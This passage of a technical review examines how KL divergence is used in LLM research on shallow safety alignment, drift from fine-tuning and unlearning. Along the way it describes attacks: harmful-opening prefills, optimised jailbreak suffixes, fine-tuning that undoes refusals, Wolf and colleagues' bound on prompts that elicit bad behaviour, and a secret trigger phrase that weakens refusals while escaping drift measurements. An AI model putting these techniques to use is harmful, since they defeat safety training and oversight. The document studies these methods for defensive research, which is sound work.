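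Even then, a small difference at each token can matter. Suppose the aligned model has a 2% chance of breaking off to refuse at every position in a harmful answer, and the base model has a 0.1% chance. The divergence is only 0.04 nats per token. If both models write freely for 100 tokens, the aligned model breaks off 87% of the time and the base model 10%. Teacher forcing doesn't show this difference because the text continues with the harmful answer whatever the model would have done.

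The sampled responses are therefore better evidence than the low divergence. They show that Llama-2-7B-Chat often fails to recover from a harmful opening, but not that its protection disappears. The rate of harmful responses rose only from 51.5% after 10 harmful tokens to about 57% after 40.

The refusal openings are good evidence that the start of a response influences the rest, but they don't show that safety training works only by producing such openings. A base model can learn from ordinary text that "I apologize, but I cannot" seldom precedes a set of instructions. An aligned model may have learnt other things as well.

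### Training beyond the opening

Qi and colleagues tested whether deeper training helps by training Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 examples, each containing a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model learned to refuse immediately. The rest of the time, it first received between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer and learned to refuse from there. They also included ordinary requests in the training to preserve the model's usefulness.

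The divergence from the base model rose considerably at later tokens of the harmful answers, and the model recovered from harmful openings far more often:

| Harmful tokens supplied | Harmful responses, original model | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The higher divergence mostly confirms that the training worked as designed, since a model that has learned to switch to a refusal mid-answer must differ from one that carries on. The model's resistance to attacks absent from its training is more informative. The success rate of an attack that adds optimised text to the request fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one benchmark, and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another. The model's win rate against a reference model on ordinary requests fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. However, people could still undo its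 safety training by fine-tuning it on harmful examples.

### Protecting the first five tokens

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

Here they compared the fine-tuned model with the original on responses that the fine-tuned model wrote, and made that model's distribution the first argument of the divergence, as the chain rule requires. The divergence was again largest at the first few tokens, this time on text that the model itself had written.

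If those tokens are decisive, then protecting them should preserve safety. Qi and colleagues changed the training loss so that each token's influence shrinks as its probability rises above its original value. The weight on a token is

w_t = 2 / (1 + r^β_t),

where r is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and β_t sets the strength of the limit at position t. At the start of training, r is 1 and every token has full weight. Once a token has become ten times as likely, its weight is 2% if β_t is 2, but 89% if β_t is 0.1. The researchers set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

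Models fine-tuned on harmful examples with this loss gave harmful responses 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. Harmless training data can also weaken safety. After training on a summarisation task, the rate of harmful responses was 3.2% with the limit and 23.4% without it, and the quality of the summaries was almost the same. The drop in performance was larger on a set of mathematics problems, where the limit reduced accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%.

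This is good evidence that the opening matters in ordinary use, because the researchers intervened on it directly. But the later tokens could change almost freely, so a model protected this way might still be vulnerable if someone supplied a harmful opening.

### Why training might concentrate on the opening

Qi and colleagues suggest that the training data do little to change the model's predictions for later tokens. People who write example responses don't normally begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with refusals almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely trained to recover from one.

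Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on how training changes a model. Training a model to predict a token raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. This factor is 0.99 for the first word of a refusal if the base model gives that word a probability of 0.01, but only 0.001 for a later word with a probability of 0.999, because the model can already complete the refusal by itself.

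The theorem assumes that the base model gives every token after some point a probability above 1 − ε. The sensitivity of these predictions to a change in the weights is then less than a constant times √(2ε). With a small enough learning rate and a fixed number of updates, the updated model's predictions for those tokens therefore stay close to the base model's.

In practice, the assumption holds only loosely. Lyu and colleagues measured the base models' probabilities along 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. Both rose sharply after the first few tokens, but only to levels they put at around 0.5. At 0.5, the force is still half its maximum and √(2ε) equals 1, so the theorem no longer usefully limits the later changes. Lyu and colleagues present the measurements as support for a softer version of the assumption. The measurements make the explanation plausible but don't show how much of the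 effect it accounts for.

The explanation also suggests that depth is not the only thing that matters. If a model tends to continue whatever it has begun, harmful text could redirect it at any point, even in the middle of a refusal. Lyu and colleagues tested this by placing a harmful passage at a random point in a refusal and letting the model continue. They compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, each with different further training, using passages of 50 tokens:

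| Further training | Harmful responses, passage at the start | Passage within a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Recovery from a harmful start | 9.0% | 22.3% |
| Recovery at the worst of 32 random points | 11.0% | 3.4% |

Qi and colleagues' method of training on harmful starts also removed most of the weakness to harmful passages within refusals, though Lyu and colleagues emphasise what remained. Training with harmful passages at random points removed more of this weakness and worked about as well when the passage came at the start. Both versions still gave harmful responses about 21% of the time when the response started with a harmful passage of 100 tokens, twice the length used in training.

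A plot of divergence along harmful answers wouldn't reveal the weakness within refusals, because none of the forced texts starts as a refusal and then turns into a harmful answer. High divergence at token 50 of one text therefore doesn't show that a model is protected at token 50 of every text.

### A high divergence late in the response

Later studies treat divergence beyond the opening as a sign that a defence works differently from ordinary safety training. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a system prompt to instruct a model to write two lines before it replies, one about the user's intent and one with its decision to comply or refuse. They then use reinforcement learning to improve the decision.

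Their measurement includes both kinds of comparison. The forced text is the original model's answer to the last message of a conversation designed to jailbreak it:

- **Same prompt, before and after training:** This compares two models. The divergence was spread over the early part of the text, peaked near the place where a decision would normally appear, and then faded.
- **With and without the prompt, before training:** This compares one model in two contexts. The divergence was large at the first token and the distributions remained apart throughout.

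Ma and colleagues conclude that training acts on the assessment and the decision, but the forced text is an ordinary answer that contains neither. They inferred where the decision usually occurs from other text, which the models wrote themselves. At the peak, the models are therefore predicting the continuation of an answer that doesn't follow the required format, rather than a decision.

The effect of the prompt alone also shows that a divergence can persist without the model becoming much safer. The two-option version of the prompt raised Llama-3.1-8B's average rate of safe responses to such conversations only from 59.9% to 66.3%, while training raised it to 90.4%. For Qwen3-8B, the prompt raised the rate from 46.1% to 71.8%, and training to 93.4%. Both trained models also refused more harmless requests.

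Direct tests of the decision are more convincing. When Ma and colleagues forced the decision to be "refuse", even the untrained models always replied safely. When they forced it to be "comply", the trained models remained much safer than the untrained ones, so training had changed the reply as well as the decision. The researchers then forced a refusal followed by the start of a harmful reply. The trained Llama model resisted short openings well and longer ones less well, but the trained Qwen3 model did only slightly better than its untrained version. Ma and colleagues therefore describe their defence as shallow by design.

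Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim about depth in *SAVeR²*. They train reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, to identify harmful intent as part of that thinking. The trained models' divergence from the base model stayed high throughout responses to harmful requests and low throughout responses to general ones. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence of a deep and persistent change.

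Their description doesn't specify who wrote the scored text. If the text consists of the trained model's own responses, the high divergence could come largely from a new way of reasoning and refusing, since the training teaches a standard sequence of steps. If the text consists of harmful answers, the divergence would be better evidence that the model resists continuing them. The average at each position includes only responses long enough to reach it, so changes along the curve may partly result from shorter responses dropping out.

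The trained models resisted attacks well. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of safe responses to one set of jailbreak prompts rose from 53.2% to 98.4%. In another test, its score for recognising risks in its reasoning rose from 24.6% to 77.9%, which supports the claim that training changed more than the final answer. However, the jailbreak attacks alter the user's request and leave the model to begin its own response. They therefore don't test whether it can recover once a harmful answer has begun, which is what Qi and colleagues mean by "deep".

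### Tokens that the base model favours

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, object that KL divergence averages over the whole vocabulary and can hide tokens whose probabilities training failed to change. The general point is sound. Suppose a base model gives a harmful next word a probability of 0.1. If training eliminates that word, this adds only 0.11 nats to the divergence, computed with the aligned model's distribution first. If training instead shifts two equally likely punctuation marks to 90% and 10%, this adds 0.37 nats. A position could therefore have a fairly high divergence even though training left the harmful word's probability unchanged.

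Bach and colleagues propose counting "base-favored" tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. On harmful requests, they counted about 45 at the start of a response and 35 after the fifteenth token, compared with 30 and 25 on ordinary requests. They interpret these tokens as signs of incomplete safety training.

But the count of base-favored tokens doesn't measure what training missed. Each model's probabilities sum to one, so some tokens must be base-favored whenever the two distributions differ. The count includes a harmful word that training successfully cut from 0.5 to 0.001, but leaves out one that stayed at 0.5. The most frequent base-favored tokens were also mainly punctuation and formatting. The comparison used a Llama 3.1 base model and a Llama 3 aligned model, so some differences may come from the version change.

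Their experiment with generation is more useful. At each step, they lower the score of every token that the aligned model favours less than the base model does, by an amount proportional to the difference between the two models' scores. This is the amplification formula that Goodfire used to find rare behaviours, applied only to those tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this method cut the rate of harmful responses after a four-token harmful opening from 47.5% to 0.2%, with little change on most general benchmarks.

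The drop in harmful responses suggests that the aligned model already leaned towards safer continuations after the opening, but too weakly, because the method can only amplify changes that safety training had already made there. The method also raised the divergence from the base model. Without it, the divergence fell from about 1.8 nats at the start to 0.5 later on, and with it, from about 10 to 6. This rise isn't independent evidence of safety, because the method pushes predictions away from the base model's by design.

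### How long a prompt has to be

A theoretical use of KL divergence predates all this work. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two distributions, one well behaved and one badly behaved:

P = α · P_bad + (1 − α) · P_good.

Safety training makes α small, but a prompt changes the weights. Text typical of bad behaviour is evidence for P_bad, just as formal wording was evidence for a formal letter in the earlier example. If β is a lower bound on the average conditional divergence KL(P_bad‖P_good) for the next sentence, given earlier sentences drawn from P_bad, then each further sentence from P_bad typically multiplies the odds of P_bad by at least e^β.

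If α is one in 100 million and β is 5 nats, each sentence multiplies the odds by about 150. After four sentences, they are roughly five to one in favour of bad behaviour. With β at 20 nats, one sentence is enough. In general, Wolf and colleagues prove that there is a prompt of

(1/β) · ( ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4 )

sentences that brings the model's average behaviour score within ε of a level that P_bad is guaranteed not to exceed. The scores run from −1 for bad behaviour to 1 for good. Making bad behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9/β sentences to this length, or about 1.4 if β is 5.

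A protective system prompt also offers only limited help. If the divergence per sentence in the opposite direction is at most β′, each sentence of the system prompt adds about β′/β sentences to the length that the theorem guarantees will work, apart from a smaller term for random variation.

Nobody can extract the two parts of the mixture from a single model, so the experiments compare two models. For one behaviour, disagreeableness, Wolf and colleagues used Llama-2-13B-chat as the good part and a version fine-tuned on disagreeable statements as the bad part. They estimated β at 20 nats per sentence and β′ at 30, which would mean about 1.5 extra sentences for each sentence of a system prompt. The chat model's predictions approached those of the disagreeable version as more of that version's text appeared in the context. A line fitted to the fall in divergence put the turning point at about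 three sentences, close to where the chat model's own responses changed. A protective system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

Wolf and colleagues treat a large divergence as a weakness in the model, whereas Sun and colleagues treat it as a sign of protection. Wolf and colleagues compare good behaviour with bad, while Sun and colleagues compare a model before and after training. The further apart the good and bad behaviours are, the more clearly each sentence of a prompt points to one of them. Wolf and colleagues' estimate of β was five times as high for the chat model as for the pretrained model, so they conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out with a prompt.

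The theorem also assumes that P_bad behaves badly after every possible prompt. Training a model to recover from harmful text makes this assumption less likely to hold, because the model learns to refuse after text that, under the theorem, counts as evidence for bad behaviour.

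## Use in measuring drift from fine-tuning

Training a model to answer chemistry questions can make it worse at writing code. Researchers call such losses catastrophic forgetting, and many try to explain them by drift, the divergence between the model before and after training. They measure drift by giving both versions the same prompts, so it reflects a change in the model rather than in the context.

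Drift measures different things on different prompts. On prompts from the new task, it shows how far training moved the model in the area it targeted. On prompts from an old task, it puts an upper bound on how much performance on that task can have fallen. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) derives such a bound from the chain rule and Pinsker's inequality. If the sequence-level divergence on the old task's prompts is 0.02 nats, the success rate can change by at most √(0.02/2), or 10 percentage points. Over a 500-token response, that divergence averages only 0.00004 nats per token. Drift on general text, such as web pages, can be compared across many models, but the text may contain little of either task.

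Nobody can test every ability a large language model had before fine-tuning. It would therefore be very useful to predict damage to those abilities from a measurement on the new task, but no theorem guarantees that this is possible. In principle, fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour a great deal on chemistry questions and not at all on code.

### The claim in RL's Razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, report that drift on the new task predicts forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and in a further experiment trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. Some versions of Qwen learned by supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and others by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The researchers then tested these versions on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, general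 knowledge and coding. Reinforcement learning reached similar scores on the new task with much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to KL(base‖trained), averaged over prompts from the new task. They don't specify whose responses they scored when measuring it in language models. Estimating a sequence-level divergence in this direction would require responses from the base model.

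Shenfeld and colleagues got their strongest result, an R² of 0.96, by fitting a quadratic curve to data from a small image classifier. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the fitted curve accounts for. The same kind of fit for the language models gave an R² of 0.71, and the researchers attribute the remaining variation to noise in their estimates of divergence and accuracy.

The classifier first learned to label pictures of digits and clothing, then trained further on digits alone. Any label of the right parity counted as correct, so "0" was an acceptable answer for a picture of a 4. The researchers measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. Each picture needs only one prediction over ten labels, so the divergence is easy to compute, and the researchers could do about 500 runs per training method.

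Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether drift causes forgetting. Suppose any even label counts as correct for a picture of a 4, and the base network gives each of the five even labels a probability of 0.12 and each odd label 0.08. Training could reduce the odd labels to zero and raise each even one to 0.2, or it could put all the probability on "0". Both score perfectly, but KL(trained‖base) is 0.51 nats in the first case and 2.12 in the second. When they chose the training labels to keep the network as close as possible to its starting point, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

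This is good evidence that the training method matters mainly through the distribution it produces, at least in the classifier. Reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the base model because it strengthens correct answers that the model already gives. For language models, the evidence that drift causes forgetting is only correlational.

### The weaker correlation in Retaining by Doing

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but a weaker link with drift. They trained models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown) in three ways:

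- **SFT:** supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from a larger model.
- **Self-SFT:** supervised fine-tuning on correct answers that the model itself gave before training.
- **GRPO:** a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores several answers to each question and compares them.

For two small models, they estimated KL(base‖trained) from 100 examples. Each cell gives this divergence, followed by the average drop in accuracy on other tasks in percentage points:

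| Model and new task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7; 25.3 | 1,254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 | 1.5; 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

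Across all 18 results, the correlation between divergence and forgetting is 0.52. GRPO has the smallest divergence and the smallest drop in every row. But between the two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, the one with the larger divergence caused more forgetting in only two of the six rows.

One paper reports an R² of 0.71 and the other a correlation of 0.52, which corresponds to an R² of 0.27 for a straight line. The gap is therefore larger than it first appears. The direction of the KL divergence can't explain the gap, because both papers put the base model first. In the image classifier, the opposite direction predicted forgetting almost as well, with an R² of 0.93.

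Pooling the tasks explains much more of why the overall correlation is lower. Supervised fine-tuning on Countdown gives divergences in the hundreds, while those for the other two tasks never exceed 61, yet accuracy drops by similar amounts. Values this large are probably sums over whole responses, so response length may account for part of the difference. Within each task, the correlation is much higher, at 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown. The corresponding R² values, 0.56 to 0.81, are in line with the 0.71 from *RL's Razor*. However, each correlation is based on only six results and is due in large part to the difference between GRPO and the other methods.

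The number and range of the models also affect how easy it is to see a relationship between drift and forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with gentle and aggressive settings, which spreads out both quantities. Chen and colleagues report one setting per method in their table. Even if the 18 results were independent, the 95% interval for their correlation would run from about 0.07 to 0.79.

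### Tests in 2026

Later results are mixed. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) measured the per-token divergence on the training data for two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Higher divergence correlated with more forgetting of instruction following and mathematics on one dataset, but the correlation was often negative on another, BioASQ. Each correlation used only six results, so neither finding is strong.

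Davion and Rui (2026), in *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trained 27 adapters, small sets of extra weights, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They scored the trained model's own responses with its distribution first, which is one half of the matched design described earlier. The rank correlation between drift and the change in old-task accuracy was −0.19 when they averaged drift per token and −0.48 when they summed it over each response. Both correlations are negative, so more drift tended to go with a greater loss of accuracy.

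Measuring drift per token ranked the adapters quite differently from measuring it per response, because average response lengths ranged from 5 to 622 tokens. One adapter had a divergence of 4.10 nats per token but only 20.6 nats per response, since its responses were about five tokens long. Another had 0.09 nats per token and 40.4 nats per response. Old-task accuracy never changed by more than 3 points on average, so there was little forgetting to predict.

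Two other papers report results that seem to contradict the claim. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its old abilities than one trained by supervised fine-tuning, although it diverged more from the base model. *CRAFT* (2026) found less forgetting after tasks with more drift, with a rank correlation of −0.65 over 11 tasks. But *CRAFT*'s training method measures drift and then keeps a smaller share of the updates that drifted furthest, so its result isn't a real counterexample.

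Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, question whether a model has to learn from its own answers to avoid forgetting. They repeated the experiment in which Chen and colleagues found the most forgetting, which trained Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU. Supervised fine-tuning with a lower learning rate and smaller batches matched GRPO on the new task and caused essentially no forgetting. In a tool-use experiment, gentler settings reduced performance on the new task by 1 percentage point but preserved 9 points on the old ones. Smaller updates would probably also reduce drift, so these results are compatible with the claim in *RL's Razor*, but they weaken the case for reinforcement learning.

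*GFT* (2026) uses the average divergence on the training data as a proxy for forgetting, and *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes a "KL-forgetting law" in its theory. The evidence supports using drift to tell gentle training from aggressive training on one task, but not to rank similar methods or compare forgetting after different tasks without also testing the old abilities directly.

### How large is a large drift?

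A drift of 0.1 nats per token is hard to judge without a baseline. One baseline is the divergence between models that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the full next-token distributions of Pythia models trained with different random seeds. It uses five seeds for each model size, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and 4,662 tokens of general text. In a sample of individual tokens, the divergence ranged from 0.01 to 2.87, with middle values of about 0.41 (in nats, if the logarithms are natural). The models agreed more on frequent tokens and function words than on rare tokens and content words.

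Models trained from different seeds became less alike between about 256 and 2,000 training steps, even as each kept getting better at predicting text. Models can evidently improve in different ways, so drift alone doesn't show that a model has got worse.

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, compared many kinds of change on 10,000 passages of general text. These are their median divergences, in bits per byte of text:

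| Models compared | Median divergence |
|---|---|
| Late in training, 1,000 steps apart | 0.011 |
| Different random seeds | 0.12 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Before and after 8-bit quantization | 0.44 |
| Random pairs of the same model type | 0.95 |
| Random pairs of any type | 2.2 |

At roughly four bytes per token, 0.12 bits per byte is about 0.33 nats per token, close to the 0.41 that Fehlauer and colleagues found for tokens in the middle of their range. By this measure, fine-tuning typically moves a model about three times as far as changing the seed does. The fine-tuned models varied widely, with a mean of 1.5 bits per byte.

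The scale is only approximate, though. Kishino and colleagues estimate the divergence as half the variance, across passages, of the log ratio of the two models' probabilities for each whole passage. They don't compare full next-token distributions. If one model is slightly better throughout every passage of code, for example, the small differences add up within each passage and can inflate the variance. That might help explain why 8-bit quantization appears to matter more than a change of seed. In the study of quantized models described earlier, some versions were within 0.01 nats per token of the original.

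Two models trained from scratch with different seeds also start from different weights, whereas a fine-tuned model starts as a copy of its base. A closer control is to fine-tune the same base twice with different seeds and measure how much the two resulting models differ.

### A small divergence from a trusted model

If a base model is safe and training barely changes it, the trained model might be safe too. *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a question on the online forum LessWrong, asks how far this argument can be relied on. It suggests that limiting how far training moves a model makes bizarre solutions less likely. For example, a model that has learned to carry someone out of a burning building through the front door is unlikely to blow up the building instead, unless something similar has worked before. The post adds that limiting changes in a model's actions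 doesn't limit how much the outcomes change.

One commenter in the discussion objects that the divergence mostly constrains individual sentences. It can keep a model from writing gibberish, but the model could still write fluent paragraphs that lead to reward hacking, where it gets a high score without doing what the designers wanted.

The mathematics gives some support to both sides. Sort all possible responses into "harmful" and "other". Merging responses like this can't raise the KL divergence, so the sequence-level divergence limits how common harmful responses can become. If the base model gives one in a million times, the highest possible rates after training are:

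| Divergence per response | Limit from KL(trained‖base) | Limit from KL(base‖trained) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10 nats | 76% | over 99.9% |

A very small divergence is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour little, and the evidence is stronger when the trained model is the first argument of the divergence. When the base model is first, as in *RL's Razor*, responses that the base model almost never writes can become common while adding little to the divergence.

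But even a small total divergence can matter. If fine-tuning makes a model always give a response that it previously gave one time in a million, its divergence from the original model is at least ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. Over a 1,000-token response, that averages 0.014 nats per token, about a thirtieth of the 0.41 nats between seeds. A complete change in behaviour can therefore produce a per-token average that looks negligible. The average can be even smaller for an AI agent that takes hundreds of steps, because the chain rule sums the divergence over the whole task.

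Many reinforcement learning methods subtract a penalty proportional to KL(trained‖base) from the reward. This doesn't cap the divergence, because a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. Chen and colleagues found that removing the penalty from GRPO made little difference to forgetting, except when they trained Llama models on instruction following. If each stage of training is penalised only for moving away from the previous stage, small changes can also add up to a large one.

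A fine-tuned model that stays close to its base model also keeps the base model's faults. If a few weight updates make a safe base model harmful, as in the harmful fine-tuning described earlier, the base model's past behaviour does not predict how the updated model will behave.

### Drift that depends on a prefix

All these limits apply only to the prompts used in the measurement. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests 99% of the time before training. After training, the rate is still 99%, except that it falls to 50% when a certain phrase appears in the system prompt. KL(trained‖base) is then 1.61 nats when the phrase is present, as in the earlier refusal example, and zero when it is absent.

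If one harmful request in 10,000 comes with the phrase, it adds only 0.00016 nats to the average divergence per response. A test with 1,000 randomly chosen requests would probably contain none of these. If the phrase is a secret password that nobody would write by accident, adding more ordinary prompts won't help.

Ordinary training can have a milder effect of the same kind. A model trained to use tools might change a great deal when its prompt lists tools and hardly at all otherwise. Fehlauer and colleagues warn that an average over contexts can hide such variation, and they report divergences separately for different kinds of token. A study of drift could do the same for different kinds of prefix.

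Finding such a drift requires both of the comparisons in this field. The researcher feeds the same text to the base model and the trained model, with and without the prefix, which takes four runs:

| Prefix | Base model, with and without it | Trained model, with and without it | Drift after the prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to answer in French | Large | Large | Small |
| Phrase that weakens refusals after training | Small | Large | Large |

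An instruction to answer in French changes both models' predictions, so a large effect of the prefix on the trained model isn't suspicious in itself. The second pattern shows that training has changed how the model responds to the prefix. Reporting the largest drift for any prefix, as well as the average, would reveal this pattern, but only if the researcher included the phrase among the prefixes.

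## Use in unlearning

Unlearning means removing particular knowledge from a trained model, such as a person's private details or the text of a copyrighted book, while leaving the rest intact. The researcher supplies a forget set of examples the model should lose and a retain set of examples it should keep. The ideal result is the retrained model, which is the model the same training would have produced without the forgotten data. Many studies measure how close an unlearned model is to the retrained model by comparing the two in the same context.

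### Why the standard is a retrained model

A model retrained without the forget set can still guess some of the forgotten answers, so an unlearned model that never gives them will differ from it. Suppose the forget set describes a novelist called Carmen Ruiz, and someone asks which language she wrote in. The retrained model might answer "Spanish" 30% of the time just from the name. If unlearning pushes this down to 1%, the total variation distance from the retrained model is at least 0.29, and KL(retrained‖unlearned) is at least 0.78 nats. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) proves lower bounds of this kind for any set of answers that a method suppresses and the retrained model would still give. The paper argues that a refusal or a uniform guess is therefore often the wrong target.

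Test scores also show this. On MUSE-News, a benchmark built from BBC articles, Cong and colleagues report that the original model scored 64.4 on knowledge of the articles to be forgotten, while the retrained model scored 31.7. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the forget set badly, reduced both this score and the score on the retain set to zero.

The retrained model is usually unavailable outside experiments. Miao, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* that anyone who had it wouldn't need to unlearn anything. They study models that a company has fine-tuned on private data, and compare the unlearned model with the public model the company started from. They use text that played no part in the fine-tuning to measure how far the two models differ for other reasons, and correct for that difference. They also score only the tokens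 that carry the answer, such as the name in "The author of the Harry Potter series is J.K. Rowling", because the rest of the sentence mostly repeats the question.

### Three uses of divergence

Studies of unlearning use divergence in three ways:

| Use | Text | Comparison | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of forgetting | Forget set | Unlearned and retrained models | Small |
| Test of side effects | Retain set | Unlearned and original models | Small |
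| Training loss | Either set | Model in training and a chosen target | Small by design |

The table omits divergence from the original model on the forget set because it shows only that the model has changed. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) made a small model unlearn Korean in several ways. One method raised its average loss on Korean text from 3.5 to 35 nats per token, and another raised it to 12.4, about the loss of a uniform guess over the vocabulary. Both models were far from the original, but they can't both have been close to the retrained model.

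### Measuring the distance to the retrained model

Vasilev, Herold and colleagues (2025), in *Unilogit*, measured this distance directly for versions of Llama 2 7B that had unlearned part of MUSE-News. They ran the models on 100 samples from the forget set and averaged the KL divergence between each model's predictions and the retrained model's. The model unlearned with their own method, Unilogit, was closer to the retrained model than those unlearned with NPO and UnDIAL.

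They also measured the divergence between the retrained model and the starting model. This baseline matters because a method can change a model substantially and still leave it further from the retrained model than it was before. As in studies of drift, the divergence between two models retrained with different random seeds would give a second baseline, since an unlearning method does not need to get closer to the retrained model than that.

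Unilogit turns the model's own predictions into training targets. At each position of a forget-set text, it lowers the probability of the actual next token to one divided by the vocabulary size and scales up the other tokens' probabilities so that the total is still one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a name with a probability of 0.9 falls to 0.00003, and a runner-up with 0.05 rises to 0.5.

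That is a plausible guess at what the retrained model would do with a private name. But the same rule applies to "of" after "in the middle". If the retrained model gives "of" a probability of 0.9, its divergence from the target at that position is at least 9 nats. Vasilev and colleagues acknowledge that the method treats all tokens alike and suggest weighting them by importance. The average divergence similarly doesn't separate the names the model should forget from ordinary words any model would predict.

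### A divergence between truth ratios

Cong and colleagues also report a KL divergence from the retrained model, but it doesn't compare next-token distributions. They used TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and had Llama 2 7B unlearn 5% of the authors. For each question about those authors, the truth ratio is the model's average probability for several wrong answers divided by its probability for a paraphrase of the right one, with both adjusted for length. The ratio is low if the model can answer the question and nearer to 1 if it can't.

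The researchers took the log of every ratio, smoothed the values for each model into a curve, and calculated the KL divergence between the retrained model's curve and each method's. EASE, their own method, subtracts an estimate of the forget set's influence from the model's scores each time the model predicts a token. The last column of the table gives TOFU's standard measure, the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the truth ratios. A high value means the test found little difference from the retrained model.

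| Method | KL(retrained‖method) | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASE | 0.016 | 0.013–0.078 | 0.92 |
| ULD | 0.050 | 0.025–0.132 | 0.73 |
| SimNPO | 0.268 | 0.164–0.610 | 0.99 |

The intervals for EASE and ULD overlap, so it isn't clear which is closer to the retrained model. SimNPO looks clearly worse by KL divergence but has the best p-value of the three. This may be because a few extreme ratios can raise the KL divergence a lot but barely affect the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses only the largest gap between the two cumulative curves.

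None of these values is comparable with a per-token divergence. The truth ratio is 1 for a model that gives the right answer and each wrong answer a probability of 0.2, and also for one that gives each of them 0.0002, although their next-token distributions would be very different. The curves also don't show which question each ratio came from, so two models could favour the right answers to different questions about the authors and have identical curves.

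### A small divergence that hides a leak

Even a divergence between the full distributions can fail to reveal a leak, depending on its direction. Suppose the forget set contains a private letter. The retrained model would write it one time in a billion. The unlearned model writes it 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the retrained model. KL(retrained‖unlearned) is only 0.01 nats, because it weights each output by its probability under the retrained model, which is tiny for the letter. KL(unlearned‖retrained) is 0.15 nats.

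*Temper-Then-Tilt* (Block, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two measures. The "retain error" is KL(retrained‖unlearned). The "forget error" is the average absolute difference between the two models' probabilities on text drawn from the forget set. In the example, the forget error is 0.01. If the same 1% were spread evenly over 1,000 letters, the retain error would still be 0.01 nats, but the forget error would be a thousand times smaller.

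They apply these measures to a method that trains a classifier to tell retained text from forgotten text, then multiplies the original model's probabilities by the classifier's estimate that the text is retained. They prove that a good classifier guarantees a small retain error. The guarantee for the forget error weakens as the forgotten data becomes more concentrated, and they construct cases where the error does grow this way. The divergence could therefore look acceptable even when a model has memorised a few specific texts.

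To address this, they flatten the original distribution with a temperature above 1 before applying the classifier. In the task of making Llama 3.1 8B forget 5% of the TOFU authors, this gave an average p-value of 0.91 on the standard test, compared with 0.79 for the next best method.

It also lowered the average probability of the right answers in the retain set from 0.99 to 0.42, but the model's written answers overlapped with the reference answers almost as much as before (0.98, down from 0.995). This drop in probability suggests a divergence from the original model of roughly 0.9 nats per token. A test of side effects based on divergence would therefore show a large change, but someone reading the model's most likely answers would see hardly any, because flattening a distribution doesn't change which token is most likely.

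### The case for a bounded training loss

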